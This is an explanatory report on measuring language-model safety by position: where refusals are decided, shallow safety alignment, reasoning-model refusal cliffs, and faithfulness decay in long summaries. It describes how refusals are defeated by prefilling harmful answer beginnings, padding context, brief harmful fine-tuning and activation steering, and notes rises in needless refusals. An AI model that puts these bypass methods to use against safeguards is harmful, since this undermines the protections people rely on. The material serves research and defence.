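# Measuring AI safety behaviour by response length and position

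## What does it mean to measure safety by length and position?

A safety evaluation tests whether a language model behaves acceptably, for example by declining to help with a crime, telling the truth or following its operator's rules. Most evaluations give one score to each response, or to each run of an automated task, and then average the scores. Measuring safety by position means recording where each piece of behaviour occurs in an answer, conversation or task, and calculating a separate rate for each position. Interest in this has grown because models now write answers many pages long and carry out tasks with hundreds of actions, while many standard tests still consist of one question and one short reply.

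### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence. Each added token stays in the sequence, even if later tokens contradict it. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the response, the model computes P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) for each *t* in turn. The 500th token of the response therefore depends on both the prompt and the 499 tokens the model has already generated.

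A model's context window is the text it can draw on at any moment. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, current Claude models have a window of up to a million tokens and can produce at most 128,000 tokens per request, roughly the length of a novel. The request and the response as it grows both count towards the window. The request usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model, such as "answer only questions about our products". Many models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer. These reasoning tokens are part of the output, so the first sentence a user sees may come several thousand tokens into the response.

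An agent is a model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, searching the web or sending a message. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for coding agents. The user makes a request, and the model either calls a tool or gives a final answer. If it calls a tool, the software appends the result to the context and runs the model again. Each pass through this loop is an agent step. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling such workloads, explains that the agent software must resend the whole history each time: the system prompt, the task, every earlier reply and every tool result.

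### The behaviours and their scores

Three behaviours concern us here: refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and obeying instructions.

To measure refusal, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and calculate the share it declines, called the refusal rate. A second language model, the judge, usually decides which replies count as refusals. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used this method with XSTest, which matches dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar words (how to kill a neighbour, how to kill a Python script) to reveal needless refusals too. One of the researchers also rated 250 outputs by hand, across all the tasks the judge scored. Agreement with the judge was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable but leaves room for error, and if the judge made more errors on long texts, the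 results would look as if the model's behaviour had changed.

Agents need a further measure because an agent can complete part of a harmful task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and recorded both the refusal rate and a harm score between 0 and 1 for how much of each task the agent completed. They point out that the refusal rate counts an agent that declines at once the same as one that declines after gathering information or calling outside services. A single label per run therefore doesn't record where in the run the agent refused.

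Truthfulness covers factual accuracy and faithfulness, which are easily confused. A statement is accurate if it is true of the world and faithful if the source given to the model supports it. A summary of a mistaken document can therefore be faithful but false. For short questions, evaluators compare the reply with a known answer. For long answers, they commonly split the text into separate claims, check each against a reference and report the share that the reference supports. This method suits the study of position well because each claim has a place in the text.

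Obedience to instructions is the easiest of the three to score when a program can check the result. IFBench, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used, includes a script to test for instructions such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. But an instruction like that applies to the whole response, so obedience to it can't be scored sentence by sentence. Only standing instructions, such as "write in French" or "never mention a competitor", have an obedience rate at each position, because a model can follow them in one place and break them in another.

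### Scales of position

Position is the point in an output, conversation or agent run where someone measures a behaviour. It means little unless the writer says which of these scales it refers to.

Within a single response, the unit of measurement is the token or the sentence. Generation depth is the number of tokens the model has already produced in that response. Across a conversation, the unit is the turn, which is one user message and its reply, and turn depth is the number of turns already completed. In an agent run, the unit is the step.

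The scales are nested, and a position that is late on one can be early on another. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step had about 119,000 tokens of history as input and produced 214 tokens. An agent on its fortieth step may be only a sentence or two into its current response. Turns and steps also advance at different rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found that each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A report that a model "gets worse over time" could refer to any of these scales, and a result on one can't be assumed to hold on the others without further evidence.

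Authors also differ in what they call a "turn". Some count each message as a turn, which doubles the number of turns. Zhu and colleagues call the user's side of an exchange a "request". In this report, a turn is always a full exchange, meaning a user message and the model's reply.

The protocol of Luz de Araujo and colleagues shows what a measurement on the turn scale looks like. They first generated dialogues of more than 100 exchanges. They then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history at all to the whole conversation, and placed the same test questions after each cut. The text up to the cut is a prefix, and a question inserted in this way is a test item. If *h*ₖ is the history up to turn *k*, *D* the set of test items and *s* a score of 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, the rate at turn depth *k* is

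rate(*k*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *s*(reply to *x* after *h*ₖ), summed over all items *x* in *D*.

This is a position-conditional rate, meaning the share of outputs that are safe at one stated position. Because the same items are used at every position, a difference between turn 10 and turn 90 cannot come from harder questions at turn 90.

### Position, output length and context length

Three quantities tend to rise together, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

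Output length is the length of the finished response. The tenth sentence of a twelve-sentence answer has the same position as the tenth sentence of a hundred-sentence answer, but the output lengths differ. Long answers may go with harder questions and be worse from their first line, so finding more errors in long answers than in short ones does not show that the errors are near the end.

Context length is the number of tokens the model reads when it produces the next one. It normally grows with position, because whatever the model writes becomes part of what it reads. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, measured this growth in Deep Research, a Microsoft 365 agent that searches company documents. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call to the model. If that agent misbehaved more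 at call 30 than at call 1, the logs alone would not show whether the cause was the number of steps or the amount of text.

Context length and turn depth can vary separately, however. A user who pastes in a 100,000-token contract and asks one question has created a long context at turn depth zero. Hadeliya and colleagues separated the two by adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, some random and some coherent prose, before the agent had taken any steps. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused less often. Context length alone can therefore change refusal rates, in a direction that depends on the model.

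In ordinary use, the context can also shrink while the step count rises. When a session nears the limit of the window, agent software often performs compaction, replacing the history with a short summary. Zhu and colleagues detected at least one compaction in 9.7% of their sessions, counting only drops of 64,000 tokens or more. The handling of reasoning text also varies between models. According to Anthropic, some older Claude models drop earlier chains of thought from the context once a new user turn begins, whereas newer ones keep them. Two models at the same turn depth may therefore have quite different amounts of their own earlier output in context.

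### Why an average can mislead

Suppose that two models each write answers of 100 sentences. In Model A's answers 5% of sentences are unsafe, wherever one looks. In Model B's answers 1% of sentences are unsafe in the first four fifths and 21% in the last fifth. An average over all positions is the sum of the rate at each position multiplied by the share of the text found there, so for Model B it comes to

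0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 0.8% + 4.2% = 5%.

Both models score 5%, so nobody could tell them apart from the score alone. Marking each whole answer as a pass or a fail does not help either. If sentences fail independently, the chance of at least one unsafe sentence in an answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, for Model A, and 1 − 0.99⁸⁰ × 0.79²⁰, or 99.6%, for Model B.

Yet the difference matters in practice. In Model B's answers, 84% of the unsafe sentences (4.2 out of 5) fall in the last fifth, so a filter that checked only that part could catch most of them. The same filter would check a fifth of Model A's unsafe sentences.

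The rates in 100-sentence answers don't show whether Model B's rate rises after the eightieth sentence or in the last fifth of an answer whatever its length, perhaps because the model tends to end with advice. If it rises after the eightieth sentence, capping answers at 80 sentences lowers Model B's average to 1%, so it appears five times as safe as Model A. Allowing 200 sentences raises the average to 13% if the rate stays at 21% after the eightieth, although the model hasn't changed. If the rate rises in the last fifth, the average stays at 5% at all three lengths, and shortening the answers gains nothing. Evaluators therefore need to test outputs of several lengths and state whether they measure position from the start or as a fraction of the whole.

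Averages of this kind also depend on the assumption that failures can recur. When a single failure decides the outcome of a run, as when an agent leaks a password, the hazard is more useful. The hazard is the probability of failure at a given position among runs that have not already failed.

### Three questions, and how long real use is

The subject contains three questions, and evidence on one is often offered as if it answered another:

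1. Does behaviour change with position?
2. Does position itself cause the change, or does something else that varies along with it, such as the topic or the length of the context?
3. Does the change occur at lengths that people actually reach?

Plotting the rate of a safety behaviour by position can show whether the behaviour changes. Finding the cause of a change requires an experiment that holds other factors fixed. Judging whether the change matters in practice requires records of real use, many of which have become available in 2026.

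Ordinary conversations are short. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted the chatbot replies that users answered. The median was three per conversation in publicly shared ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok chats, and two in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared with users' consent. The count omits chats that ended after a single reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of three user turns and a 95th percentile of ten in customer-service conversations from a live system. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that dialogues of 100 exchanges, the length they used, are longer than 99.99% of WildChat conversations. Many users would therefore encounter a weakness that starts at the fifth turn, but very few would reach one that starts at the eightieth, although a determined attacker can always prolong a conversation to reach it.

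Agent runs are longer than ordinary chats, and their lengths vary far more. Arya and colleagues found a median of 13 model calls per session in Deep Research, against 3 in Microsoft's ordinary enterprise chat, and a 99th percentile of 160 against 52. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, the median was 25 tool calls and the 99th percentile was 1,438. Durations vary just as widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median Claude Code turn at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

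When session lengths vary this much, the typical session is a poor guide to where the agent's actions take place. The sessions collected by Zhu and colleagues had a mean of 101 tool calls, four times the median of 25. Since each session contributed at most 25 calls to the first 25 positions, at least three quarters of all the tool calls came later. A safety test that stopped at the median length would have missed all of those later positions. The sessions came from only 43 developers, including the researchers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

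## Where in a response is the decision to refuse made?

Refusal is well suited to token-level study because a model that refuses usually does so in its opening words. To locate the decision, let *r*(*t*) be the probability that the finished response is a refusal, given the prompt and the first *t* tokens. The response can still go either way while *r*(*t*) is near one half, and the outcome is settled once *r*(*t*) comes close to 0 or 1 and stays there. Researchers can estimate *r*(*t*) by running a model many times from the same prefix and counting the refusals. Many have instead measured something else, such as a signal inside the model, which accounts for much of the disagreement between their results.

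### Shallow safety alignment

Chatbot developers first train a base model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which gives an aligned model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this further training mostly changes the first few tokens of the output. They called this shallow safety alignment. Their main evidence came from Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of models with downloadable weights that are now several generations old.

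The aligned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then made base models, which had no safety training, begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models learn from ordinary text how refusals usually continue, so they can finish one that somebody else has started. Safety training could therefore produce a good benchmark score by teaching little more than the opening words.

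To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the aligned and base models one token at a time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far their probabilities for the next token differ. For position *k* of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* it is

KL(*k*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)], summed over all tokens *v*,

where *P*(*v*) and *Q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to *v* after *x* and *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁. Identical predictions give zero. Suppose, to simplify, that the next token can only begin a refusal or continue the answer. If the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If they give it 2% and 1%, the divergence is about 0.004.

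Qi and colleagues calculated this along harmful answers to the 330 instructions, generated by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards disabled. The result for position *k* shows whether, after *k* − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions still differ from those of a model without safety training. They differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Averaging by token position could miss some later resistance, because a model is most likely to stop at the end of a sentence, and sentences end at different positions in different answers. But the researchers found the same pattern when they let the aligned models continue the harmful answers. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful responses rose from almost nothing to more than 50%.

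The usual training methods give a model little opportunity to learn to refuse partway through a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, and people rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own replies. Once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

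*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the same effect. Autoregressive consistency is, roughly, a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Once a refusal has started, a base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training has little error to correct at the later tokens. According to the paper's main theorem, the corrections stay concentrated before some early cut-off position through repeated rounds of training, and predictions after that position remain close to the base model's.

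Shallow alignment also helps explain why further training can undo a model's refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, which does not show that safety behaviour in general depends on the opening words. Researchers have traced some refusals to particular components of a model, but the survey points out that this does not make safety as a whole a filter added on top.

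### Refusal by generation depth

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) studied much longer beginnings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They trained a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then placed the first *d* tokens of such an answer in another model's response, as if that model had written them, and let it continue. They counted a refusal if the next 50 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot". Repeating this for different values of *d* gives the refusal rate by generation depth, measured as the number of inserted tokens.

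With no inserted text, the models refused nearly all the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. With 25 tokens inserted, about one sentence, many models refused less than 10% of the time, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Most of the drop therefore occurs within the first few sentences of inserted text, and the thousands of tokens after that reduce refusals only a little further.

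The scoring is rather strict. A model fails if it refuses only after 60 tokens, or if it changes the subject without using any of the expected phrases. More importantly, the rate covers only responses whose harmful beginning was supplied by somebody else, so it does not measure how often models produce harmful answers without one. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer to 0.5% of harmful requests. If it breaks off 10% of those answers, it completes a harmful answer to 0.45% of requests. If it breaks off 60%, the figure is 0.2%, a difference of one request in 400. But an attacker who can write the start of the response can supply a harmful beginning every time, so for that attacker the same change cuts the success rate from 90% to 40%.

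While the models were continuing harmful text, their internal activations still clearly indicated that it was harmful. Zhang and colleagues interrupted answers every 25 tokens and inserted the assistant header, the formatting sequence that normally marks the start of a model's reply. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the header to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations outside its training data. When they applied the probe to the inserted harmful texts, it still caught nearly all of them 2,500 tokens in. A probe on the last token of the answer did considerably worse.

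The signal that the probe read could also affect what the models wrote, which isn't true of every signal a probe can read. When the researchers let models continue from the inserted header, most of the well-aligned ones refused again, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of harmful text. So the models had the information they needed to refuse deep into a response, but made little use of it in ordinary generation.

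Another difficulty is that newer models sometimes recognise that the inserted text is not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless questions on which each model had a stable preference, such as a choice between two kinds of video game. They inserted text that argued for the opposite preference and later asked the model whether it had written all of its side of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. It also returned to its usual preference in many cases where it had not identified the insertion.

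In a separate test, the inserted text described seriously harmful actions by the model, and Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of it. That test had no genuine transcripts for comparison, so some of the 88% may reflect reluctance to admit bad behaviour. Either way, a high refusal rate after a forced beginning may overstate how well a model would recover from a harmful beginning it wrote itself.

There is little evidence on the models of 2026. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to inserted beginnings than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it improves on most other measures of alignment. A curve like the one for Claude Sonnet 4 would show at what depth the two models begin to differ, which an overall comparison like this can't.

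### Training that reaches later positions

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. After 500 tokens of inserted harmful text, the original model refused 0.4% of the AdvBench requests and the retrained model refused 58.1%. On three other benchmarks, the retrained model refused between 47% and 61%, against at most 1.3% for the original. Despite this large gain, the retrained model still refused less often as the inserted text grew longer.

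Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect by changing the order of the training data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of replies so that the safe reply becomes more probable relative to the unsafe one. Ordinary DPO takes the pairs in random order, whereas theirs went from easy to hard in three stages. For each token *y*ₜ of an unsafe reply they then calculated the suppression,

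δ(*t*) = log *P*_before(*y*ₜ) − log *P*_after(*y*ₜ),

which is positive wherever training has made the unsafe token less likely. Over positions 20 to 100, the average for three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the ordered version. If the logarithms are natural ones, training had cut the probability of a typical unsafe token by a factor of about 27 in the first case and about 8,000 in the second. Forced beginnings also became less effective. With Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, they produced harmful responses 60.0% of the time after ordinary DPO and 23.5% after the ordered version.

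The figure of 3.3 means that ordinary DPO had already affected these models well past the opening tokens, yet forced beginnings still defeated it more often than not in Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that δ(*t*) tracks the exact wording of one unsafe reply. A model can become much less likely to produce that wording and still give the same help in different words.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin every reply with a short assessment of the request and an explicit decision to comply or refuse, before writing the answer. They deliberately used the early tokens for safety rather than trying to spread it over the whole response. A token-by-token KL comparison showed that training mainly affected this opening passage. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply that followed was safe in every case, even before any training. Because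 the decision has a definite place in the text, a program can read it. The method also increased needless refusals. One version based on Llama 3.1 refused 20.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 10.0%.

### When a token is written and where it stands

Most language models write from left to right, so the first tokens they produce are also the first in the text. Diffusion language models can produce tokens in a different order. They start with a row of blanks and fill it in over a series of denoising steps, easiest blanks first. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream. When these models refused, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading candidates within the first 8% of the steps and at a position within the first 8% of the text.

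The researchers then fixed a short phrase in the response before the first denoising step and varied where it stood. For LLaDA, these are the shares of harmful replies to StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests:

| Place of the phrase in a 128-token response | Base model, refusing phrase | Aligned model, compliant phrase |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 93.9% |
| 12.5% | 16.6% | 71.9% |
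| 25% | 35.1% | 51.1% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 29.7% |

Every phrase was present from the first step, so the differences between the lower five rows come only from position. A phrase near the start of the text had by far the largest effect, but even one three quarters of the way through changed many outcomes. A phrase there could not affect a left-to-right model until the model had written the first three quarters. Dream was more sensitive to position. Its aligned version gave harmful replies 74.1% of the time with a compliant phrase at the start, 5.1% with the phrase at the 75% mark, and 1.9% with no phrase.

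A refusal signal appeared at some step in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model then wrote a refusal word in only 4% of them. The signal lasted about a third as long as it did in safe answers. As in the left-to-right models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the activations or predictions contained evidence of a refusal that did not appear in the text.

### Reasoning models

When a model writes a chain of thought first, the outcome could in principle change at any token of the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, came close to measuring *r*(*t*) directly. They first checked whether the chain of thought affects the outcome. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains,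 so the prompt alone does not always determine the outcome.

Next they divided chains of thought into sentences and restarted the model after each successive sentence, ten times from each point, so that it wrote the rest of the reasoning and the answer afresh. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Widely varying scores mean that the outcome is still open at that sentence, and matching scores mean that it is settled. (The use of this method as a general test design comes later.)

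The two models tested this way behaved differently. Compliance scores converged early, often after the first sentence, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. In one example, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. Another small model that imitates R1 scored 1.00 and 0.13 from the same two sentences, so both models may have learned this association between wording and compliance from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores converged more gradually along the chain of thought, possibly because OpenAI had explicitly trained it to reason about safety rules before answering, but two models are too few to tell.

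This part of the study used only 32 prompts per model, which the researchers chose because different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes. Such prompts are well suited to finding where in a response the outcome is decided, but they are not typical.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested a much broader set of prompts, about 2,500 harmful and 2,900 harmless, and got a different result. They cut chains of thought from four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length, and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals among the eight. This equals 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. If all prompts were alike, 0.2 would mean a split of about 95 to 5. The two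 findings about GPT-OSS-20B are compatible, since most requests are clear enough to settle early, and a gradual change on a few finely balanced ones would hardly show in the average.

Whether a model will refuse can often be predicted from the start of its chain of thought. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the first token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe scored the first higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. The first token's text alone predicted almost nothing in most of the models. Good prediction does not prove that the reasoning has no effect, because an outcome can be likely from the start and still depend on the reasoning that follows.

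Some chains of thought swung from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or back. The researchers sampled 100 answers from before and after each swing and found that between 71% and 92% of the swings, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the answers. A reader who looked for the decision at one of these swings would therefore usually pick the wrong sentence.

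### The refusal cliff

A third group of researchers found the important change at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to calculate a refusal score at any token,

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at that token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. In poorly aligned models the score climbed as the reasoning began and stayed high through most of it. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which make up the fixed marker that closes the chain of thought. The researchers named this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, two models that did better on their safety tests, showed little or no cliff.

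This appears to contradict the resampling result, in which the first sentence often determines the outcome, because here the intention to refuse lasts until the final tokens. The choice of models explains some of the difference but not all of it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in both studies, and its outcome is determined early in one, while its intention to refuse drops sharply only at the end in the other.

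The measures differ more than the models do. Resampling estimates whether a response will end in refusal or compliance. A probe detects a pattern in the activations, and the meaning of that pattern depends on the probe's training examples. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary requests. These sets differ in subject as well as outcome, so the probe may respond partly to a harmful subject. In that case, a high score halfway through the reasoning would show that the model represents the request as harmful, but not that it intends to refuse. The opening sentence could then make compliance likely while the probe's score stayed high almost to the end.

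The cliff is still more than an artefact of the probe. The researchers identified a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, that lowered the score at the cliff. Disabling them brought the rate of harmful responses below 10% in poorly aligned models. Cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once also led to more refusals. These results are compatible with an outcome that is predictable from the first sentence, because a later intervention can still change a predictable outcome. Resampling doesn't alter the model's later processing, so it can't show which parts of that processing the outcome depends on.

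There is also evidence that the refusal signal drops at the start of the reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring activations along directions they associated with refusal. The readings were fairly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reading fell in the distilled models but stayed high in the chat models. The size of this effect ranged from 20% to 189% on the researchers' index across the three pairs they compared.

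Their experiments on behaviour are stronger evidence than the readings. When they made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B start its reasoning with a single safety-related word, harmful responses to StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. This agrees well with the resampling results for the same model. They also trained an artificial token to have the same effect. It reduced harmful responses to 2.2% when placed at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning. A second token, trained in the same way for the very beginning of the prompt, gave a rate of 41.9%, slightly worse than with no token.

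Refusal in a reasoning model can also depend on both the model's activations and the chain of thought it has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues altered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to turn refusals into compliance. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the original chain of thought, and in 94% when the model wrote a new one under the altered activations. About half of that effect remained when they kept the new chain of thought but returned the activations to normal. A test that examines only the activations or only the text can therefore miss a change in the other.

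Nearly all of this work on reasoning used models with downloadable weights, most with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Sentence-by-sentence resampling requires inserting text into a model's chain of thought, which some closed models do not allow. For those models, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had to write imitation reasoning into the visible reply, where it may well affect the model differently.

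## Are the later parts of a long answer less truthful?

A long answer can contain a hundred separate claims, and the model can get any of them wrong, so truthfulness doesn't depend on the first few words in the way that refusal often does. A claim can be false or unfaithful to its source. It can also be dishonest, if the model makes it despite having evidence that it is untrue. A model can also be dishonest by concealing information it has. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both false and unfaithful claims, so results that seem to conflict sometimes concern different faults. Most of the evidence on how truthfulness varies with position in an answer is about faithfulness to a source.

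### Faithfulness in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four models to summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all released in 2024 and small for that time. Each was prompted to write short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the document's length. For documents of 7,000 tokens, the long summaries averaged between 751 and 925 words, well below the 1,400 to 1,750 requested. The researchers discarded summaries that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs, a common fault at this length.

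To score a summary, they had a language model break each sentence into atomic facts, each a single piece of information. A second model then estimated how well each piece *d* of the source document *D* supported each fact *a*. The fact's score is the best result it gets from any one piece:

score(*a*) = max Entail(*a*, *d*), over all *d* in *D*.

A score near 1 means that some passage clearly supports the fact. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. They then measured the drop at the end by subtracting the last part's score from the average of the first four.

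| Model | Scores from first fifth to last, long summaries of 8,000-token documents | Mean drop, short summaries (points) | Mean drop, long summaries (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69, 0.61 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77, 0.67 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79, 0.78, 0.79, 0.78, 0.73 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87, 0.83, 0.87, 0.89, 0.81 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

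The last two columns show averages of the published figures over the eight document lengths, where one point equals 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about the first row. Its main text reports the fall from 0.76 to 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B, but its appendix reports the same figures for GPT-4o mini and twice lists the scores shown here for Llama.

Three of the four models clearly became less faithful at the end of long summaries. Mistral mostly did not, and at several document lengths the first fifth of its summaries was the least faithful. The last fifth of Llama's summaries also scored 1 to 12 points below the average of the other four fifths for scientific papers, medical articles and government reports, depending on the collection and document length.

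The averages only partly support Yang and colleagues' description of the problem as more severe in long summaries. Compared with short summaries, the drop in long ones was about two points larger for Llama and Qwen, slightly smaller for GPT-4o mini and almost absent for Mistral. GPT-4o mini's long summaries did score lower overall, but its short ones, at around 170 words, fell just as far at the end. If the drop began after a certain number of tokens, the short summaries should not have shown it. The drop seems to occur at the end of a summary whatever its length, so position as a fraction of the whole describes it better than the number of tokens generated.

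### Possible causes of the drop

The end of a summary might be less faithful only because it covers minor details that are harder to get right. To check, the researchers compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. Llama's faithfulness scores fell below 0.6 in the last part, while those of the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. So a summary can end faithfully, at least for news.

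However, the human summaries in that collection are lists of highlights with no concluding remarks, whereas models often finish with a general statement about the whole document. The scoring method checks each fact against one piece of the source at a time, so an accurate generalisation drawn from many passages could score badly. That would lower scores in the last fifth of both short and long summaries. Human ratings of the final sentences would show how much of the drop comes from the scoring method.

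Yang and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each piece of text contributes to the next prediction. In their view, a model relies more on its own text and less on the source as its output grows. In Llama, the weights they calculated were nearly four times as high for the final sentence as for the first and middle ones, but in Mistral all three weights were similar.

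This evidence is only correlational and comes from two models. The researchers did not change the attention weights to see whether faithfulness changed with them. A final sentence also has more of the model's own text before it than a first sentence does, so attention is likely to shift somewhat even if the shift does no harm. Mistral is also a weaker contrast than it appears, since its short summaries ended with a drop at seven of the eight document lengths.

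The researchers then tried four remedies on documents of 7,000 tokens, where plain Llama had a drop of 10.3 points. BooookScore, which summarises the document in chunks and then merges the results, cut the drop to 2.0 points and raised the last part's score from 0.64 to 0.75. MInference, which processes long inputs with sparser attention, reduced the drop to 7.0. LongWriter, a version of Llama trained to write at length, reduced it to 6.5, even though its summaries averaged 3,291 words, about four times as many as Llama's. These figures are rough, because Llama's scores at the same document length were up to four points higher in the main experiment.

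The fourth remedy, AdaCAD, changes how each token is chosen so that the output follows the source more closely. It improved the first four parts but left the last at 0.64, which widened the drop to 15.8 points. If the drop happened mainly because the model neglected the source, AdaCAD should have helped the last part most.

### Factual accuracy and answer length

When an answer has no source document, its claims have to be judged against the facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for biographies of 183 people. They changed only the requested length and checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support it. The share of supported claims was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as a virus, the share fell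 only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Those percentages compare whole answers of different lengths, but a later experiment in the same paper measured support by position. In ordinary biographies, 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence had support, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. Most of the decline came by the second sentence because a biography tends to open with the best-known facts about a person.

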